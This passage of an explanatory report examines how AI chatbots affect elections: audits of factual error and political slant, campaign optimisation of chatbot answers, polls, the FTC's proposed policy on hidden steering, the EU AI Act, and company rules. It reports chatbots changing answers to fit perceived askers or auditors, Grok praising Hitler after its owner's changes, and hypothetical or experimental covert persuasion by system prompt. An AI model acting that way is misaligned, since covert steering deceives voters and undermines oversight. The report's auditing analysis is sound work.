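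These scores can be consistent with the liberal lean that Stray and colleagues found in most models' ordinary answers, because the two tests used different requests. Anthropic asked the chatbot to argue each side and checked whether it did so equally well. Stray's participants rated answers to requests that didn't ask for a side. A chatbot can argue both sides equally well when asked and still lean when it explains an issue in its own voice. The second situation is closer to that of a voter who asks what Measure 12 would do.

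In October 2025, OpenAI took a different approach and graded each answer separately for signs of bias, such as voicing a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully. It estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real traffic showed any such sign. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, so the share among political answers must be higher. The gap between OpenAI's figure and Forum AI's 90% comes largely from what each organisation chose to count and which answers it calculated the percentage from.

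A chatbot's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. The Washington news outlet NOTUS asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, and got a summary of what critics and supporters say. When asked whether moderate Republicans should support him, ChatGPT called him "a poor fit" for those who want fiscal conservatism or traditional law-and-order policies. A reader who saw only the second answer might suspect a conservative slant. To check, an auditor would have to ask whether moderate Democrats should support the Republican candidate and compare the two recommendations. If ChatGPT advised against crossing party lines in both cases, it would be fitting its advice to the supposed voter, as Törnberg and Schimmel found models do with auditors.

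Some slants appear in what a chatbot refuses to say. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. A single refusal looks like caution, but it is evidence of a slant if the same model will criticise leaders of freer countries on request.

An auditor needs only one answer and one reliable source to establish an error. A slant requires many matched pairs, because chance and small differences in wording make one answer in any pair come out better. Suppose a chatbot gives the left-wing side the better answer in 55% of pairs and the right-wing side in the other 45%. For an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, an auditor would need about 780 pairs:

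(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

With 20 pairs, the expected result would be 11 to 9, which an unbiased chatbot would often produce too. The pairs also have to cover many subjects, or the audit will mostly measure the chatbot's view of a single one, such as buses. And someone must still decide when two sides deserve equal treatment, which raises the dispute over a neutral baseline again.

A lean measured one month may be gone the next. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million responses about the 2024 US election, led by Sarah Cen, now at Carnegie Mellon University. The study tracked how strongly models linked the candidates with various adjectives. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris gained on "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", while Donald Trump gained on "competent"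 and "trustworthy". The researchers warn that the change of candidate did not necessarily cause these shifts. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can see how AI systems affect politics and have a say in it.

### Campaigns that try to change the answers

Political campaigns also monitor chatbots. The two chief analytics officers of Harris's 2024 campaign built Caucus AI, which records what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT say about candidates in each state and which sources they use. Campaigns use another tool, CampSight, for the same purpose, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026).

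Some groups go further and try to change the answers. Marketers call this answer-engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation. American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates, told NOTUS it now publishes its opposition research in a form that chatbots can search easily. Strategists also recommend plainly written pages on a candidate's background and policies, repeated across many platforms. They believe Gemini relies more on YouTube, which Google also owns, and Grok relies more on X. American Bridge's president said that "nobody has written that playbook yet", and most operatives in both parties had hardly begun six months before the election.

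NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that Orchestra, a public relations firm close to the Democrats, commissioned the marketing company Evertune to study the Senate race in Georgia. According to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, the company ran 63,000 prompts through six AI products in July 2026. The chatbots kept citing the detailed, clearly labelled issue pages of the Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, and his Republican opponent, Mike Collins, did worse. Nationally, the Republicans had the advantage on the economy. They had repeated one account of energy and government costs, which the chatbots reproduced more coherently than the Democrats' scattered arguments.

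The Georgia comparison involves two candidates who differ in much more than their web pages, and Evertune sells services for changing what chatbots say. A campaign could test the advice properly by rewriting a random half of its issue pages and checking whether chatbots cite those more often. The finding about the economy is more relevant to hidden influence, because it describes a slant that no developer chose. Chatbots may present a party's position more clearly if that party repeats it more consistently, even when their makers want them to be neutral.

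Campaigns' own pages are still a small part of what chatbots cite. In the audit by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, campaign websites supplied 4.6% of about 1.57 million citations, compared with 17% for local and regional news and 10.8% for national news. But when the auditors asked about the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten decisive races, the share of reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. A group that publishes opposition research therefore has its best chance of being cited when a voter has already heard the accusation and asks whether it is true.

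Openly persuasive campaign material can become hidden influence once a chatbot blends it into an answer, as can state media articles in training data. A citation lets voters trace the source if they look at it.

### From answers to voters

Audits examine chatbots' answers but don't measure how those answers affect readers. If 5.9% of answers about voting could mislead someone, the number of lost votes depends on how many people asked, how many believed the answer and how many checked the date elsewhere. The effect of a slant is harder to estimate, because there is no accepted way to convert a score for even-handedness into a change of opinion. Shu and colleagues came closest when they measured a small shift in opinion among people who read GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries, but they had to recruit readers to do it.

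Auditors also choose questions without knowing how often people ask them. An error about an obscure filing rule counts as much as an error about the election date, although far more voters would encounter the second. Most audits start a new conversation for each question, while a regular user's chatbot may adapt its answers to months of earlier conversations.

Chatbot answers appear to reach voters. Haines told WTOP, in an interview about CampSight, that people used to ask canvassers at the door about something they had seen on social media. Now, he said, they repeat a ChatGPT answer about the candidate and ask whether it is true.

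## What the public and politicians say they fear

Voters who tell a canvasser what a chatbot said may doubt that the answer was accurate, doubt that it was fair, or doubt neither. Pollsters often ask about chatbots' accuracy, less often about their bias, and hardly ever about influence that users don't notice.

### The few polls that ask about both harms

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to do several things. Forty-seven percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to "provide accurate information", while 45% trusted it not much or not at all. Only 32% trusted it to "make unbiased decisions", and 56% did not.

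The gap suggests that people distinguish between the two qualities, but it doesn't show how many fear a political slant. One item is about information and the other is about decisions, which might make people think of hiring or loans. "Bias" can also mean racial and gender bias, which was the worry in an earlier Pew survey covered by KIRO 7.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British survey of people who had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election. Most of these users found the chatbots accurate (87%) and politically neutral (62%), but nearly three times as many saw a partisan bias (38%) as found them inaccurate (13%). However, people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics probably trust it more than others do, and a user swayed by a slant they hadn't noticed would also call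 the chatbot neutral.

Most other recent US polls cover only one of the two harms or mix them. They include AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

| Poll (all 2026) | Subject, with key wording | Result |
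|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 29 July–10 August, 1,036 adults | Confidence that information from AI is "reliable and factual" | 49% not very or not at all confident |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | AI's effect over ten years on "the accuracy of news and information online" | 51% expect a negative effect, 12% a positive one |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February, 2,502 adults who do not use chatbots | "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | A major reason for 45%, a minor one for 30% |
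| The Center Square, 1–4 June, 2,585 voters | Trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information | 57% trust it not very much or not at all |
| Verasight, 6–16 March, 1,000 adults | Comfort with using a chatbot "to help you decide which candidate to vote for" | 63% not comfortable |

The Verasight result is the most directly political, but Verasight did not ask respondents for their reasons. They may be uncomfortable because they expect wrong facts or a slant, or because they think voters should make up their own minds. Discomfort was similar across parties, at 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats.

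Distrust of AI's accuracy has fallen. In the AP-NORC surveys, the share of people with little or no confidence in it dropped from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on facts rose from 8% to 16%. That is close to the 18% who said the same of media reporting, and above the 12% for each party's campaign messages. None of these pollsters has repeated a question about political slant, so their data can't show a comparable trend for it.

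AP-NORC also found that 20% of adults thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, while 42% found it difficult. Many people don't find checking easy, even though anyone can in principle check a fact such as a ballot deadline.

The survey question closest to hidden influence comes from a reader poll by the Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 96% agreed with a statement about AI influencing people "without users realizing it". The respondents were readers of one newspaper who chose to answer, so they don't represent the public. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about possible uses of AI, and 55% were very concerned about political propaganda and 53% about the manipulation of human behaviour. Those items cover fake videos and automated social media accounts as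 well as chatbots.

### What a question about "misinformation" leaves out

In September 2026, two news researchers wrote in *Politico* magazine that voters were "unknowingly being served partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The technology site Slashdot linked to the article under the headline *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The quoted complaint is about slant and concealment, and partisan talking points can be true, but someone who saw only the headline would probably think the complaint was about false claims.

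Poll questions about "misinformation" have the same ambiguity. One respondent may picture a chatbot giving the wrong ballot deadline for Measure 12, and another the accurate answer that omits every argument against the tax. Both say they are worried, and the pollster counts them together. The Center Square's question about "accurate and unbiased" information has this problem too. The respondents in its 57% could all doubt AI's facts, all doubt its fairness, or be any mix of the two.

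Even the word "factual" is ambiguous. When AP-NORC asked people what mattered to them in information they considered factual, 63% said it was extremely or very important that it give more than one viewpoint, and 56% said the same about leaving out opinions. By those standards, the one-sided answer about the bus tax is not fully factual, although every sentence in it is true. Some of the 49% who lacked confidence in AI's facts may therefore have been thinking of slant.

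A pollster could separate the harms by describing each one, for example by asking people how worried they are that a chatbot will "state something false about a candidate" and then how worried they are that it will "state only true things but leave out one side". Asking a random half of the sample these questions in reverse order would show whether the order affects the answers.

### Republican objections to "woke" AI

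Many Republicans object that developers build progressive views into their models. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes President Trump as "waging war" on what he calls "woke AI". In a speech on 23 July 2025, the day he signed an executive order on the subject, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. This objection is to slant, so it would apply even if the models made no factual errors.

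Conservative organisations have tried to supply evidence for these fears. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, examined Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI. Political Bytes (2026) quotes Burtell, who works at the institute, as saying that "AI is persuasive and it also leans left", and that the combination may influence people's beliefs about policy. There is evidence for both claims, but the strongest persuasion results come from chatbots that researchers told to argue for one side. Shu and colleagues tested slant that users had not requested and found that it changed readers' views only slightly. The institute wants companies to disclose what values they build into their systems and how they test for bias.

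MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of the conservative Media Research Center, comes closest to describing hidden influence. It argues that AI users "do not recognize the slant" in what they read, based partly on interviews by another organisation, CNTI, in which chatbot users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted news media. Users who trust chatbots may miss a slant, but they could trust them just as much if the answers were fair. The centre's case depends on its own audits, which found that chatbots favoured left-leaning news sources. Fox News's coverage of this work mentions "hallucination", the invention of plausible falsehoods, as a separate reason for distrust.

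At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company's Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She called this defamation and part of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives in Google's AI. The invented accusation is a factual error, but showing a pattern of bias would require asking Gemma the same question about many Republicans and comparable Democrats. If it invented scandals about both parties equally often, that would be evidence of a serious accuracy problem rather than partisan bias.

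### The letter about the president's use of Grok

Many Democrats worry more about who controls a chatbot. On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, Representatives Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump about reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. According to those reports, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, which US forces did a few weeks later. Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

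In the letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), Raskin and Garcia call the technology "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" and give separate examples of each fault. For errors, they cite an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They also cite reports that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. They don't name Grok in either case.

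Raskin and Garcia write that designers can bend chatbots to their "commercial, political, or personal agendas", and take their examples of manipulation from Grok. Musk reportedly directed Grok's engineers to embrace sexualised material, and Grok later generated millions of sexualised images. He also had Grok changed so it would stop giving "politically correct" answers, and in July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler.

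These cases are good evidence that an owner can change what a chatbot produces, but weak evidence of hidden influence, because the chatbot's praise of Hitler was obvious and the images were not an attempt to change anyone's beliefs. The public knows about these cases, as it does about Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa, because they were conspicuous.

The reported conversation about Venezuela is closer to what Raskin and Garcia fear. They don't dispute Grok's answer, and they mention that Venezuelan exiles in the United States did celebrate. An accurate forecast of public feeling could still steer a president if it left out the risks of an attack or the need for Congress's approval. But we can't tell from one reported exchange what else Grok told Trump or whether Musk had shaped the answer, and Trump may have decided before he asked.

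Raskin and Garcia insist that the White House preserve its staff's prompts and the chatbots' replies as presidential records. These records would help with both harms, because a later reader could check each claim and see what the answers omitted. Establishing a slant would be harder, because investigators would need to ask comparable questions of the same version of Grok, which xAI might have replaced by then.

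The worry about owners extends beyond Musk and beyond Democrats. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes concern that a few companies control the main AI products and could affect what people read. It also reports criticism of conservative values "guised as neutrality". In a June 2026 CNN poll, reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies developing AI to do what is right.

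### Europe's worry about chatbots as voting advisers

European officials have focused on people who ask a chatbot how to vote. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data-protection authority warned voters against using chatbots for this. It had given voter profiles to four chatbots and compared their advice with that of established online voting guides. The far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA came first in more than half of the answers, even though some of the profiles matched other parties.

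Such advice can be both wrong and slanted. If a profile copies a small party's programme and the chatbot recommends the PVV, anyone can see the mistake by comparing the two programmes. When the mistakes keep favouring the same two parties, they also amount to a slant. Those parties were rivals from opposite sides of politics, which doesn't fit the theory that developers build in their own views. The chatbots may have favoured parties that appeared often in their sources.

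Researchers and regulators in France are preparing for the presidential election, whose first round is on 18 April 2027. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* ("AI, tell me whom to vote for"), asks how many people will ask a chatbot that morning to choose their candidate based on months of earlier conversations. An auditor who starts each conversation from an account with no history would learn little about such advice. If the chatbot has drawn on a user's private remarks about work, health and money, outsiders may have no way to judge whether its recommendation suits that person.

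Badouard is cautious about how much influence to expect from chatbots. Since the work of the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, media research has found mostly indirect effects, in which people take their views from friends and relatives who follow the news. Chatbots might differ because they seem human and can hold personal conversations over a long period. Badouard reports that laboratory studies attribute chatbots' influence more to how they select and present information. Correcting false statements would do little to address this concern. Regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are therefore bringing in specialists in computing and data analysis to develop new ways of auditing chatbots.

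### Whose slant each side notices

American politicians mention both hidden persuasion and factual error, but often use one as evidence of the other. Blackburn cited a fabricated accusation as a sign of bias. Raskin and Garcia give separate examples of each harm but draw the same conclusion from both. They quote Musk's promise to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and reply that Grok had been giving factual answers that Musk disliked. Both sides therefore describe a dispute about slant as one about accuracy. A fact-checker could settle disputes over particular claims, but not which "missing information" belongs in an answer.

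Republicans mostly blame the people who train models, while Democrats mostly blame the owners who give the models orders. Both could be right, since a model may acquire a liberal lean in training and later receive a conservative instruction from its owner. Raskin and Garcia don't discuss the liberal lean that researchers have found in most models, and the conservative groups concentrate on left-wing bias, so each side leaves out what would be awkward for it. A few letters and campaign reports are weak evidence about politicians in general, because people write such documents to criticise opponents.

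Ordinary users seem more even-handed. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious subjects. According to Free Systems, participants even placed Musk's Grok on the left. So Democrats could recognise a slant towards their own side, at least when researchers asked them to look for one.

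In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general notice that AI may be biased did not reduce persuasion, but a warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party did. People may be able to recognise a slant in either direction but mainly resist one that favours their opponents.

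## Laws and company rules: which harm each addresses

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices misleading business practices, proposed treating some undisclosed steering of AI systems as deception. The proposed consumer-protection policy is based on the Trump administration's complaint about "woke" AI. The European Union bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI, and AI companies have written rules for their own chatbots. The FTC and EU rules focus on deliberate influence and do not cover most honest mistakes.

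### The FTC's theory of deception

The proposal grew out of two executive orders. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It applies to models the government buys and lists ideas the administration objects to, such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. In a joint comment opposing the FTC's plan, the campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the order also urged hesitation about regulating models in the private market.

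In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The FTC announced a proposal in 2026, which its commissioners approved for public comment by a 2–0 vote.

The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Two law firms' summaries, ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) and Inside Privacy (2026), describe its reasoning in similar terms:

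1. AI companies promise users, in their marketing and by selling chatbots as tools for solving problems, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Users rely on that promise and mostly accept the answers without checking them.
3. A company that secretly designs its system to give worse output for the sake of another aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive its users.
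4. The company can avoid deceiving them by telling them clearly what its system puts ahead of the aims they would expect.

To support the second step, the FTC claims that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without independently checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). This figure is weak evidence of what people think a company has promised, because they may not check when little depends on the answer.

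The FTC usually considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the agency does not have to show that any particular customer was fooled.

The FTC treats errors and steering differently. It attributes hallucinations, such as an invented ballot deadline, to the limits of the technology and generally does not consider them deceptive. But if a chatbot's owner had secretly told it to hide the drawbacks of Measure 12, its answer could be deceptive even if every sentence were true. A slant that nobody chose would probably not count as deceptive, because no company designed the system to pursue a hidden aim.

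A company could not cure the deception with a line in its terms of service. The notice would have to make clear that the company was "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", in the FTC's words as reproduced by Compliance Alliance (2026). It would also have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departed from those expectations. The FTC offers no model wording. In experiments, general labels did little to reduce a chatbot's effect on people, while showing them its actual instructions roughly halved it. A notice that satisfied the FTC might therefore still leave much of the influence in place.

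The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force. The FTC published it in the Federal Register on 7 July and took comments until 31 July. The official record gives no effective date, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, though companies might still change their products to avoid an investigation.

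### Why the FTC picked Colorado

The FTC's main example of a state law that could lead to deception comes from Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed its original AI rules when the FTC acted. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must document these tools, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected. When someone brings a claim of unlawful discrimination under existing state law, the new law divides fault between the developer and the business.

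The FTC fears that a developer worried about this liability would adjust a tool's outputs for the sake of "equity", make them less accurate, and hide the change. It argues that obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving customers, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

But Colorado does not require it. A company that adjusted a lending tool to reduce discrimination could tell its customers so. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that, like the FTC, dislikes a patchwork of state rules, knows of no state AI law that a company cannot obey while also obeying the FTC Act. ZwillGen also disputes the assumption that reducing bias reduces accuracy. Early facial recognition worked well on white men and badly on many other people, and developers made it more accurate overall by correcting the imbalance.

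The Colorado law also excludes AI systems that are not intended for such decisions, so it would not apply to a chatbot that explains a bus tax. The FTC's main legal example therefore has little to do with political persuasion.

### Free speech, authority and "accuracy"

Critics who disagree about much else oppose the proposal. Purnell and Thierer (2026) wrote *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that wants fewer state AI laws. Like the three campaign groups, they regard a company's choices about what its chatbot says as speech protected by the First Amendment. They argue that officials enforcing the policy would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers matched its maker's stated ideology. They compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without announcing them to buyers.

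Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. The Court also held that deciding the right balance of private speech was not the government's job. The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency ordering an editor to either change course or print a notice that the paper puts ideology before truth.

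The comparison with newspapers is plausible. In February 2026, the FTC warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users, according to the Cato Institute. But newspaper readers know who selected what they are reading, so a hidden slant in a chatbot is more worrying, whether or not that difference changes how the Constitution applies.

The campaign groups also doubt that the FTC would apply its policy evenly. The agency's examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", both associated with the political left. Yet it took no action over Grok's replies about "white genocide" or its praise of Hitler, and the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract soon after the praise of Hitler. A later administration could use the same power against chatbots whose answers about climate or vaccines it disliked.

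The campaign groups also question the FTC's authority. They argue that the proposal would turn a rule about honest advertising into a rule about how to build a chatbot. The FTC's earlier AI cases were about what companies told customers, such as one company's claim that its chatbot could do a lawyer's job. The groups cite a precedent in which the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce principles from a policy statement against the internet provider Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers. R Street is more sympathetic to the FTC's aim of restraining the states, but thinks Congress has the main responsibility.

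Critics also question whether a whole model can be called "accurate". The campaign groups accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but they argue that the word has no clear meaning when applied to everything a model does, just as it has none for a search engine's ranking method. ZwillGen illustrates this by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these lists is false, so an official looking for a "worse output" would have no standard to judge them by.

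The dispute about a neutral baseline also arises here, but here a company could face an investigation over it. Training a model not to flatter its users raises the same difficulty. Users may prefer flattery, so a developer who removes it overrides what they want in order to give them better information.

### A narrower case the FTC could bring

The FTC could compare what a company promises about its chatbot with what it instructs the chatbot to do. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as impartial, but the system prompt tells it to promote Measure 12, leave out the drawbacks and deny taking a side. Investigators could show that the advertisement and the prompt contradict each other without deciding what a neutral answer would be. They could then run the chatbot with and without the prompt to show that the instruction changed its answers.

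Several critics accept cases of this kind. The three campaign groups concede that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. ICLE accepts cases over specific false marketing claims. ACT, a trade group, supports enforcement against a company that promises accuracy but knowingly presents a materially different product.

ICLE doubts that the companies have promised enough for anyone to show they broke a promise. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google and xAI also warn of errors. xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" may be too vague for a court to treat as a promise. The warnings are a good defence against complaints about factual errors, but a poor one against complaints about hidden influence, because a user who reads that a chatbot may get things wrong has not learned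 that its owner ordered it to campaign for a tax.

This narrower approach is the FTC's best reply, but it would not cover a slant that nobody chose, and it might not cover a company that had promised nothing about impartiality. It also gives the FTC no reason to override Colorado's law. The agency already brings cases over false claims about AI products, so it could take this approach without a new policy.

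### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

European law starts from manipulation instead of broken promises. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has five conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
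2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

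Suppose a European city holds a vote on a bus tax like Measure 12. A chatbot's owner secretly tells it to favour the tax, and this moves its users' votes by 1 percentage point, about the size of the effect on opinion in the eight-week field experiment. The owner is clearly offering an AI system. An instruction to leave out the tax's drawbacks and deny favouring either side would probably count as a deceptive technique. A slant left over from training would be harder to fit under the word "purposefully".

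The next condition is less certain to be met. Because the law requires only an aim, the owner could break it even if the attempt mostly failed. But the impairment must be appreciable, and the owner's lawyers would argue that voters who see a sentence or two in favour of a tax are still able to read the other side elsewhere. It is easier to establish whether anyone decided differently. A 1-point shift means that at least one user in a hundred did, and a large enough randomised experiment could show this without identifying any of them.

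Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, single out harm to people's physical or psychological health and to their financial interests. A changed vote fits none of these well, although a lawyer could argue that a changed result harmed everyone who had to pay the tax. The ban would therefore probably not cover a small undisclosed political slant. Nor would it cover an unintentional error about a ballot deadline, which involves no manipulative technique. The article is better suited to a chatbot that talks a lonely person into handing over their savings.

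In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. It would have delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing hidden influence. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for the most advanced models, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

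This definition covers beliefs as well as decisions, and a developer does not have to wait for an identifiable victim. But developers assess what a model could do on a large scale, and they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A model that could not run a mass persuasion campaign might pass the assessment and still slightly favor one side whenever it explained a tax.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

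Company rules can cover slants too small for a regulator to pursue. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Earlier versions barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. Under that wording, the one-sided answer about Measure 12 could be a breach even though it was all true. Broad values leave a model more room for judgment, but outsiders can more easily check whether it follows a specific rule against omission than whether it respects human agency.

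In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that limits it to legitimate means of changing people's minds, such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic also gives Claude a test: if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test works well against secret instructions. It is less useful against a slant from training, because a model that does not recognise its slant will not feel uncomfortable about it.

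Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. On political subjects, Claude should by default use neutral terms, present the main viewpoints where people reasonably disagree, and not share its own opinions unless asked. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change some of these defaults, such as by having it argue one side for debate practice, but they are not supposed to turn it against the users it is talking to.

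A model may not follow a company's written rules when an operator instructs it otherwise. The models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never refused to argue for an assigned side, but arguing openly does not necessarily break either company's rules. The field experiment is a closer test because it involved hidden persuasion. Its assistant ran on a Claude model for some users, so Anthropic's rules did not prevent an outside operator from setting up such persuasion, in this case for research.

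The two companies differ most on advertising. When OpenAI announced advertisements for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also promised not to show them near sensitive subjects such as politics and health. Anthropic announced the following month that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic's rule removes one motive for slanting answers, while OpenAI's relies on a barrier between the people who sell advertisements and those who shape the model. Neither rule addresses a political lean that comes from training.

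### How outsiders could check

Researchers could test OpenAI's promise about advertising without the company's help. They could ask ChatGPT for product recommendations before and after a brand starts to advertise, and track similar brands that don't advertise to allow for other changes. Suppose the brand appears in 20% of answers beforehand and 22% afterwards. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 6,500 answers from each period:

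(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

This is practical for one brand, but if a sponsor paid for a smaller effect, it would be much harder to detect, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Outsiders can test a chatbot for political steering by asking it matched questions, but they can't see why it leans. The three campaign groups therefore suggest that a law might require companies to publish the system prompts of commercial models. Because this text already exists, a company would not have to write a statement admitting to an ideology, and the requirement may be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. Executive Order 14319 already lets government suppliers comply by disclosing the system prompt. The groups also cite a 2026 study by Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system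 prompts.

An inspector would need access to the company's servers or to records of what the model received to confirm that a published prompt was the one in use. The campaign groups also suggest model cards, standard fact sheets about a model. Companies could eventually add benchmark scores to these cards, but the groups do not think current benchmarks are reliable enough for a legal requirement.

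R Street and ICLE put more trust in outside tests and competition. ICLE's example is Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs. Anyone could see what was wrong with those outputs, but users have no reason to leave a chatbot whose slant they haven't noticed. Competition can therefore reduce hidden influence only if someone else measures the slant and publishes the results.

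The table matches six remedies to the harm each can reduce.

| Remedy | Factual error | Hidden influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Can fix a specific false claim | Little help, since the answer may contain nothing false | Full Fact still got misinformation from chatbots after publishing its fact checks |
| Citations | Help users who follow the link | Reveal the source but not what the answer left out | Google's AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the false claim about Talarico |
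| Labels | Little help with a particular claim | Depends on what the label tells people | An "AI-generated" label had no clear effect, but showing the instructions halved the shift in opinion (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) |
| Published system prompts | Can expose outdated facts in the prompt | Can expose an operator's instructions, but not a slant from training | Post-trained models leaned further left than base models in tests by Aldahoul and colleagues |
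| Outside audits | Strong, because a reliable source settles each case | Useful, but only with many matched questions | An audit found errors in 13.9% of answers on voting logistics; detecting a 55–45 lean takes about 780 pairs |
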